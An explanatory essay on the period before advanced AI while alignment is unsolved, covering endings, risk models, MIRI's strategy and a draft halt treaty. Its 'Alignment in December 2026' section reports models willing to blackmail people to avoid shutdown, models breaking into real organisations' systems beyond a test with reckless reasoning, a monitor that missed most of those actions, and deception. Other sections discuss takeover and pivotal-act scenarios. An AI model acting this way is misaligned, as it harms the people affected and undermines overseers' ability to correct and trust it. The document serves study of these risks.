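# The interval before advanced AI while alignment is unsolved

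## What the interval is and what it would take to end it

The interval before advanced AI is the period in which nobody has built an AI system powerful enough to transform the world or take control of it, and nobody knows how to make such a system reliably safe. Both are still true in December 2026. The interval ends when somebody builds such a system or researchers solve what the field calls the alignment problem.

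Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems could get away with doing otherwise. It is a problem because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They train a system first on a vast quantity of human text and then by rewarding success at tasks, and afterwards they look at what it does. Training can leave habits that nobody wanted, which are a nuisance in a weak system but could be much worse in a strong one. Power is useful for so many goals that many kinds of capable systems might have an incentive to seek it, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its future.

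People who write about the interval disagree about what it is like, why it cannot last, how long it will run and what will end it. Their answers depend on one another. For example, someone who expects AI to take over AI research within a year or two will see little use in a plan that needs a decade of diplomacy.

### Seven endings

- Researchers solve alignment first. Developers can then build advanced AI and keep control of it, provided that they use the solution.
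- Advanced AI arrives first and takes over. This need not be a single plot: in one version that Carlsmith describes, many AI systems with different aims slip out of control separately and hold all the power between them.
- Advanced AI arrives first and happens to be safe. Some researchers have moved towards this view, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), partly because models absorb a good deal of human values from the text they train on.
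- A small group uses advanced AI to seize power. The AI does what its users want, so alignment alone is no protection; Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries to make such a seizure harder.
- Governments agree on a halt to the development of more capable AI, and it lasts.
- Capability stops rising for a long time, because the methods run out or the money does.
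- A catastrophe with no connection to AI, such as a nuclear war, destroys the industry that AI development depends on.

A halt, a plateau or a catastrophe would not strictly end the interval, because advanced AI would still not exist and alignment would still be unsolved. They are on the list because they remove the deadline for solving alignment, but the deadline would return if a treaty collapsed or one good idea ended a plateau. Alignment research could continue during a halt or a plateau and might solve the problem, which is the first ending on the list. A catastrophe such as a war that wrecked the chip factories would probably stop that research too.

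### Which AI counts as advanced

Writers use three main terms for advanced AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

The choice of milestone can move the end of the interval by decades. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a 2014 survey of experts on machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance of such machines by 2040. The same experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of that point and 75% within thirty. Someone with those views could date the end of the interval to 2040 or to somewhere near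 2070, depending on which milestone they chose. Forecasts made in 2026 give much earlier dates, but these also depend on the milestone.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it may not arrive at the same time as AGI. It could come earlier, if a system with large gaps in its abilities sped up science enough, or years later, if businesses were slow to put AGI to use.

The dangerous point is the arrival of the first system that could take control if it tried, and none of the three markers quite matches it. Carlsmith expects AI systems short of full superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in some important fields. A system that was excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at running a shop might reach that point without meeting the definition of AGI.

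### What would count as solving alignment

Carlsmith's account starts from two goals. The first is safety, meaning only that we avoid losing control to AI systems. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, faster science and expert help in managing the next, more powerful AI systems. Losing control counts as failure whatever else happens, achieving both goals counts as victory, and safety without the benefits is "costly non-failure", which would normally include a lasting halt.

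Humanity avoids the alignment problem if it never builds superintelligent agents. It handles the problem if it builds them but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, or under very tight restrictions. It solves the problem if it builds them and can safely use their main beneficial abilities. By these definitions, humanity is currently avoiding the problem, "though perhaps, not for much longer".

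This standard is deliberately modest. Carlsmith does not require that the methods work on the most powerful AI physically possible, that safety last forever, or that careful developers be able to keep pace with reckless ones. One developer could therefore solve alignment in this sense too late, when a competitor's system was already escaping control. McAleese suggests counting the problem as solved when the risk from the arrival of superintelligence has dropped to something like 1 in 1,000.

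A solution could also take quite different forms, and each would end the interval at a different time.

The cleanest way to end the interval would be a mathematical proof that no system of a given kind, including those not yet built, will ever act against its makers' intentions. Nobody has such a proof, or a satisfactory way to express those intentions as a statement that could be proved.

A working method is a more modest goal than a full solution. It is a set of training and testing techniques that keeps systems in line in practice. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes progress towards one in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Several models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training material aimed at this family of failures, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured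 rate fell to essentially zero. But the techniques depend on people reading and understanding what a model produces, which is why Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode". A method that works on today's models may not work on the next ones, and developers find out by building them, so an interval that ended this way would have no clear end date.

Leike aims for a third option, in which humans build an AI researcher about as good as they are at alignment research, satisfy themselves that it is trustworthy, and leave the alignment of superintelligence to it. This could happen much sooner than a proof, and there is some evidence that the research part is within reach. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents proposed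 training methods, ran the experiments and kept what worked. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

All ten faults, however, had public benchmarks, so an objective score showed whether a fix had worked. No such score exists for the alignment of a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues cite the worry that an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed on tasks that humans cannot judge well. A reader's comment under Leike's essay adds that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake in every piece of code and every choice of what to plot. That seems right, and better benchmark results would not solve the problem. If the trust turned out to be misplaced, the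 handover would slowly lead to takeover.

### State risk, transition risk and the value of waiting

A state risk is a danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A family living in a house with bad wiring faces a small chance of fire every night, so the longer they stay, the more likely they are to have a fire. People incur a transition risk once, in passing from one situation to another. When the family has the house rewired, the electrician might make a bad mistake, and the chance of that depends on skill and preparation and hardly at all on the date.

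The distinction appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum ("step risk" is another name for transition risk). According to the entry, people have a standing reason to get out of a state risk quickly, but there is no general presumption for or against delaying a transition risk, because the value of delay depends on what people do with the time.

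The interval involves both state risk and transition risk. The state risk is humanity's exposure to war, pandemics and the misuse of existing AI, which continues for as long as the interval lasts. If the interval ends with the arrival of advanced AI, humanity faces the transition risk all at once. Another year of waiting therefore lowers the total risk only if that year's safety work reduces the transition risk by more than the year adds in state risk.

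McAleese's rough calculation assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or a thousandth of a percentage point per year. On those figures, a year's delay removes a thousand times as much risk from AI as it adds from nuclear war. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, reports his similar view, reached by argument, that the state risks of life before AI are low compared with the transition risk from AI.

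McAleese says the one-point figure is a guess, but the comparison with nuclear war would hold even if it were ten times too high. Other new technologies give a stronger reason to hurry. Engineered pathogens might one day enable many people to kill on a mass scale, and an aligned superintelligence could help defend against them. The arithmetic also depends on someone doing the safety research. If the safety teams stopped work during a halt, the halt would prolong the risk without bringing a solution closer.

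### Alignment in December 2026

The plainest recent evidence that alignment remains unsolved is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI reported a breakout by its own models that involved the AI company Hugging Face. At that stage Anthropic regarded the intrusions as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the exercise.

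By September it had withdrawn that explanation and found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

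The failures of supervision are more troubling than the break-ins for anyone hoping to end the interval with a working method. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. When the company later ran one of its monitoring systems over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

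None of this amounts to an attempted takeover. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. Two newer models did better in one simulated test, taking severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has agreed to an outside investigation by the evaluator METR. It acknowledges that it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful future models "an unsolved technical challenge".

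OpenAI has had similar trouble. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. In October, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed deception and other misalignment, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

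Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned but still chose the title *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He and Leike both say the difficulty lies in overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. This difficulty is already starting to arise in practice. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a July 2026 report by the research organisation FAR.AI, includes in its list of the field's faulty tools some benchmarks on which models had overtaken the experts who grade them.

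## The time of perils: why a dangerous period would have to be short

Plans for getting through the interval usually assume that the period after it will be safer. The general form of this assumption is the time of perils hypothesis, which is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few decades or centuries.

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines civilisations on many planets discovering science and, with it, the power to save and take lives on a new scale. Some limit what anyone may do with that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to care so much about the outcome in 1984, when he compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He held that killing the last 1%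 would make the war many times worse, because nobody would be left to have descendants.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He put the chance over the next century at about 10% for unaligned AI and about 3% for engineered pandemics, but only one in ten thousand for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards. The future could be enormous, which is a reason to think that reducing the risk is about the most valuable thing anyone could do. A high risk weakens that case rather than strengthening it, unless the danger is temporary, as the philosopher David Thorstad showed in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

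### If the danger never ended

Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it, which makes the coming century worth v(1 − r), the one after it v(1 − r)², and so on. The whole series adds up to:

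v(1 − r)/r

If v is the value of a century like this one, the entire future is worth 4v at a risk of 20% per century and 999v at 0.1%.

Suppose this century's risk is cut by a fraction f and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings the century itself, worth v, and then the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv, whatever r is.

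For example, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of a future worth 50v, so both gains come to 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one extra century.

Under some changes to the model, a high risk does even more to weaken the case for reducing it. Taking one percentage point off the risk is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. If each century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and almost 50,000v at 0.2%. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every future century would gain only 45v at a starting risk of 20%. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023),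 Thorstad concludes that people who think reducing existential risk is very important should stop trying to convince others that it is already high.

### If the danger ends

That advice depends on the danger being permanent. Suppose instead that humanity faces N dangerous centuries at risk r and that the risk then drops to a low level, q, for good. The future is now worth:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)^N + (1 − r)^N × (1 − q)/q]

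All the terms but the last give the value of the dangerous centuries. The last term is the chance of surviving all of them, multiplied by the value of the safe future that follows. With q at 0.01% per century, that safe future is worth 9,999v. The table uses r = 20%, and its last two columns show the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Dangerous centuries (N) | Chance of surviving them | Value of the future (q = 0.01%) | Gain (q = 0.01%) | Gain (q = 1%) |
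|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 6,400v | 160v | 1.6v |
| 5 | 33% | 3,280v | 82v | 0.9v |
| 10 | 11% | 1,077v | 27v | 0.4v |
| 20 | 1.2% | 119v | 3v | 0.1v |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 4.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If safety comes only after fifty dangerous centuries, it adds almost nothing to the value of the future, which is 4.1v, compared with 4v if the danger never ended. Each extra dangerous century multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 0.8, and lowering the later risk does little to make up for that. Even if the later risk were one in a million per century, a hundred times lower than in the table, a future with fifty dangerous centuries first would be worth only about 18v.

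*High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, gives a simpler example. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but will have a long and happy life if they survive, should spend heavily on getting through it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time.

How short the period must be depends on the level of danger. At 2% per century, humanity would have a 67% chance of surviving even twenty centuries. An interval of years or decades is therefore short enough unless the risk in it is extreme, so anyone who expects advanced AI this century can meet the condition on length fairly easily. The condition on what comes afterwards is much harder to meet. A later risk of 1% per century would be twenty times lower than the risk during the perils, but the last column never rises above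 1.6v.

None of this is a reason to rush. N and r are separate inputs to the model, but in practice a developer who shortened the interval by building superintelligence before anyone had solved alignment could easily add more risk than the shorter interval removed.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

In 2022 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The discount rate is not zero*, argued that the risk will stay well above zero. Old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology becomes easier to get. The essay puts humanity's expected future at about 8,200 years. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in a comment that EA Forum's *Time of perils*, a reference entry, reproduces. Shulman thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, for seven reasons:

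- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to live through the nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production will let industry regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth.
- Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats too.
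- Advanced technology will make policies stable, so that the same AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

On Ord's figures, natural disasters contribute very little to the total risk, so most of the reduction would have to come from protection against engineered pandemics, from aligned AI and from stable enforcement. The discussion under the essay describes how the last two might work. States could jointly build and inspect the AI systems that enforce a treaty, so none would have to trust the others' machines. A rogue AI that appeared in a world already full of aligned AI would be vastly outnumbered and would have no spare resources for explosive growth.

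One participant was unconvinced and thought that attacks by misaligned AI could still carry an extinction risk of 1–5% per century. Someone replied that the risk was nearer one in a million. Neither side had data, but whether the future is astronomically valuable depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Thorstad's objections

People who think the risk is high usually blame technology for making destruction easier. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. *High risk, low reward* examines three accounts of why it might fall instead.

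The first argument appeals to wisdom. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise enough to match, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad finds that this argument lacks detail, and tests unity with a rough calculation. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would serve twenty times as many people and so have about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. For China or India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Both factors are far smaller than the 2,000-fold drop needed to bring the risk from 20% to 0.01%.

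A more exact argument, which Thorstad ranks among the best, is based on economic growth. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, existential risk is proportional to C^ε × H^−β, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures and the exponents set how strongly each affects the risk. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that spends optimally shifts towards safety. Under some conditions, this shift drives the risk towards zero.

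But AI and engineered pathogens become more dangerous because technology advances, not because people consume more. Safety research can also create danger: a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. And societies rarely spend the optimal amount on safety, because each country pays for all of its own precautions while the whole world benefits. This last objection matters most for AI, since a company that slows down falls behind its competitors.

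Space settlement would protect humanity against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take control of all life on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but building them would take many millennia, and the dangerous period would have to be shorter than that.

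The paper mentions superintelligence only in a footnote, which describes the questions as too difficult to settle there. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad addresses the closely related claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Bostrom's argument for this claim assumes that AI systems become much easier to improve as they grow more capable. According to a *Summary* of that paper, Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

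That evidence comes from decades in which humans did the research, so it is a weak guide to what happens once AI systems do much of it. The objection is also about speed, and the time of perils would still be short enough for the model if superintelligence took a hundred years to develop and then made the world safe. The more serious doubt is whether even an aligned superintelligence could keep the risk very low permanently.

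David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, examined that doubt in 2023. Bernard broke the AI version of the argument into 18 premises. Five of them concern the fall in risk:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It also removes the danger from misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever gains control of an AI that does what its user intends.
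- No unknown danger appears.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.56% chance of holding. At 50% each, the chance would be about four in a million. Bernard warns that these figures are only illustrative, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. The argument also covers more than the time of perils, with several premises about the right moral theory or the worth of the future, such as whether farmed and wild animals will have bad lives. The five premises about falling risk would have a 24% chance of all being true, again assuming independence and 75% each.

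### How likely the hypothesis has to be

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk does not need to show that the time of perils hypothesis is true. In a comment, Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50% and points out that the pessimistic argument works only if it is nearly certain that humanity will never reach one.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk per century drops from 20% to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 50% chance that it never drops. The future is worth 6,400v in the first case and 4v in the second, so its expected value is about 3,200v. Averaging the two later risks to about 10% would wrongly give only 7v. The economist Martin Weitzman argued more generally that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods, because scenarios with high rates soon contribute almost nothing. Doubt about the hypothesis therefore reduces the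 expected value of the future proportionally, rather than compounding every century.

The probability still cannot be arbitrarily small. With a 10% chance of the favourable case in the table (two dangerous centuries, then a risk of 0.01%), cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 16v. The gain falls to 1.7v with a 1% chance, and to 0.1v with a one-in-100,000 chance, the same as if the danger were certain to last forever. Faster growth in value or a lower later risk would make the gain large even at tiny probabilities, but a person's priorities would then depend on remote chances of enormous gains, which Bernard notes many people would regard as fanatical.

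*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in yearly steps and shows that assumptions about how the future's value grows matter a great deal. It combines four paths for the risk with five paths for the value of the future. One comparison considers lowering the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. If each year is worth the same and the risk otherwise stays constant, the gain equals about four hours of the world's present life. If there is a time of perils instead of constant risk, the gain is about three days. If value also grows with the cube of time, as it might while humanity spreads through space, the gain exceeds 54,000 years.

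Muñoz Morán also considers a world with two dangerous periods separated by a calm one. Adding the second period reduces the gain by only about 18% with the report's default settings, so surviving the present danger can be worthwhile even if another follows. How long the protection lasts matters more. A reduction in risk that lasts 50 years is worth about ten times as much as one that lasts five, but Muñoz Morán doubts that many interventions will work for longer than 50 years. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the report, concludes that reducing the risk has vast value only in certain scenarios that each rest on many assumptions.

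### Danger that comes only once

All these models express danger as a rate per century or per year. This works well for nuclear war, which could happen in any year that the weapons exist, but badly for a transition risk, which humanity faces once. Much of the danger from AI may be transition risk.

Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten centuries and that its arrival carries a 20% risk of extinction. Suppose also that there is no other risk before it arrives and a risk of only 0.01% per century afterwards. Humanity has to survive the arrival only once, with an 80% chance of doing so, so the future is worth about 8,000v. Whether superintelligence arrives in the first century or the tenth hardly changes this value. The risk averages 2% per century over the ten centuries, and treating that average as permanent would put the value of the future at only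 49v.

A dangerous period therefore has to be short only to the extent that its danger accumulates over time, as the background risks from war and pandemics do during the interval.

Nuclear weapons are a reason not to rely on this too heavily. Inventing them was a single event, but the danger has lasted ever since. *The discount rate is not zero* predicts the same for AI: a system could be aligned at first and become misaligned later, or criminals could steal it, so people would have to guard it as they guard warheads. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligence confers and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. An aligned system in the wrong hands would still have that power, so if Nielsen is right, the time of perils would continue after alignment was solved.

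## MIRI: from a single decisive act to a worldwide halt

If even an aligned superintelligence is dangerous, solving alignment cannot be the last step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reached a similar conclusion years ago. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. He later decided he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

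In 2017, MIRI thought the most likely way out of the dangerous period was for a careful team to use the first AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world. Since 2024, it has campaigned for governments to stop everyone, including careful teams, from building AGI.

### Working back from a good future

MIRI (2017) set out the earlier strategy in a fundraising appeal. It began with a good long-run future and asked what would most probably have come before it, then what would have come before that:

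1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about. Nobody knows enough to do this yet, and anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make a catastrophic mistake.
2. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to improve its judgement and finish solving alignment.
3. Decisions made under severe time pressure would go badly, so the acute risk period has to end first.
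4. Ending it takes some powerful new technology.
5. AGI will probably arrive before any other technology that could do the job, so the likeliest means is an AGI that carries out a few science and engineering tasks.
6. Somebody has to build a minimal aligned AGI for those tasks.
7. The project that builds it needs a large enough lead to spend time on safety, and a detailed understanding of what each part of its system is computing and why.
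8. Researchers have to steer early towards designs that people can understand and align.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list describes how events would most likely go if they went well. MIRI did not intend to build AGI itself, and its research dealt with the last step.

The acute risk period is the time when somebody might destroy the world soon after working out how to build AGI. It can outlast the interval, because the arrival of the first AGI does not end it. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years. After that, too many would have it for all of them to be careful.

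The stable period begins once nobody can destroy the world with AGI, and lasts until humanity knows how to make the long-term future go well. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a similar period, which they call the long reflection. AGI would already exist in MIRI's version, so researchers could gain years of experience with limited systems before trusting one with anything irreversible.

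Bensinger explains that "minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" describes the system's capabilities, though some readers took it to describe the alignment. He says developers should make the system as safe as they can and give it only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period. Each further capability must also be aligned and adds ways to fail. MIRI usually illustrates the level required with an AGI that can safely put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The task requires extraordinary biotechnology but very little understanding of human values. A system that could be left to shape the whole future would need far more of that understanding, and MIRI expected it to be much harder to build.

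### Why a published method would not be enough

Suppose a team found a reliable way to align an AGI for tasks like the strawberries and published it. Careful developers would adopt it, but a rival in a hurry might skip it or apply it badly. As AGI became easier to build, more groups could make a fatal mistake. If twenty groups each had an independent 5% chance of making one, the chance that at least one would is 64%.

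MIRI concluded that somebody would have to use an aligned AGI to prevent others from building dangerous ones. This is called a pivotal act, a single action large enough to move the world off its dangerous path. Yudkowsky's example is to build self-replicating nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules, that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He says he would not actually do this. He uses the example to convey how powerful the act would have to be and how far it would be from anything politically acceptable. He has another act in mind that he thinks it would be easier to align an AGI to perform, but he has not said what it is.

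### Objections to pivotal acts

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that the harm begins long before anyone acts, because an organisation that plans to forcibly shut down all its rivals, even without violence, will frighten other companies and institutions and make cooperation on safety harder. One commenter replied that every plan has drawbacks and that Critch had not compared this one with the alternative. The commenter thought a team acting alone was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together. Governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, although the danger is far easier to grasp than with AI and much less money is at stake. Yudkowsky challenged Critch to get that ban first.

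This comparison assumes that the act would work. Another participant in the discussion under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the team would do after melting the chips, since every government would then regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their factories. The team would have to be able to defeat the world's armies and then govern, or control those who did. An AGI that could do all this safely would hardly be minimal. Defenders suggested AI-driven propaganda, or nanomachines that stay behind and keep destroying chips, but only as rough illustrations. This is the weakest part of the 2017 strategy, because everything in it depends on an act that nobody has publicly described in a workable form.

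Even a workable act would give a few people enormous power. Defenders of the strategy accept that this is a serious danger, but deny that it resembles a conquest. They argue that conquerors fight over scarce things, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide more than enough for everyone, and that the team would leave the long-term decisions to humanity as a whole. This argument depends on the team keeping its word for years when nobody could force it to. MIRI's conditions for such a project included trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, and it admitted that no existing project met them all.

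Pivotal acts might also encourage a race, since a team that the winner could shut down has an extra reason to finish first. Some commenters thought this would change little, because companies already have more than enough reasons to race. That is plausible for companies, but governments would have a new worry that a foreign laboratory might disarm them. A hurried team might also act before it had properly checked its own AGI.

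Critch's alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is to change course through many acts by many people and institutions. This takes more coordination but avoids staking everything on one extreme gamble. For example, an AI company could demonstrate its systems' capabilities to sceptical outsiders, who could then help to bring in regulation. Critch also suggested developing equipment that could destroy computer hardware if an AI got out of control. Yudkowsky called this "obviously impossible in real life". A commenter on the essay paraphrased Yudkowsky as also denying that its main example, an "AI immune system", avoided politically unacceptable measures.

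About a year after the first exchange, the commenter who had raised gain-of-function research conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to banning work on more capable AI, though they had still not done so. MIRI was changing its position at about the same time.

### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had started a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) had already reported that its researchers thought AGI before 2035 more likely than they had a year or two earlier. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years. A plan that relied on understanding AGI thoroughly before anyone built it looked less and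 less practical.

Meanwhile, politics was going better than MIRI had expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the public and politicians more willing to take the risk of extinction seriously. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

In early 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. MIRI thought these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any alternative it knew of. In a comment under *MIRI’s June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a MIRI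 staff member wrote that one of the organisation's main aims was to make a halt more likely.

MIRI had lost hope that anyone could align even a minimal AGI in time, and a halt does not require an aligned AGI. Its shift to supporting a halt therefore does not mean that Critch had won the argument.

### Enhancing humans first

A halt would give alignment researchers more time, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people of present-day intelligence should attempt the problem at all. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. One possible method is uploading, which means simulating a particular person's brain in detail on a computer.

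Part of the reason is that MIRI has a low opinion of the field's judgement. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could pick a correct solution out of many wrong ones whose proponents were confident in them. Regulators would face the same problem when deciding whether it was safe to resume AI development. Soares thinks enhancement makes their job easier because the risks are much lower and it is clearer what counts as success. Others at MIRI vary in how hopeful they are about this route.

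Critics object that uploading appears to be many decades away. Selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations might take a century or two. An uploaded person might also be dangerous. Even a kind person could accidentally cause a disaster after being made superintelligent and running for millions of subjective years. Supporters reply that an upload would still think much more like a human than a trained AI model does. That is a good reason to prefer uploads to today's AI, but it doesn't show that uploads would be safe.

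The larger difficulty is time. If alignment has to wait for a new kind of human, the halt must last for decades at least.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a legal text for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles draw heavily on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would lead the coalition, initially as the only members of its executive council, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

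**Training.** The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, and consent from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ban would start below the training computation of models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations. The authors would rather limit a model's abilities than its training computation, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

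Under the proposed halt, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. They could still own the chips and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to register and gather its clusters. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 chips by its size, heat and power lines, but authorities might need two years to find all the clusters near the 16-chip limit. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China already. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

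Inspectors would check that nobody was using the declared chips for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, which in 2025 were fast enough to run a finished model but not to train a large one. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

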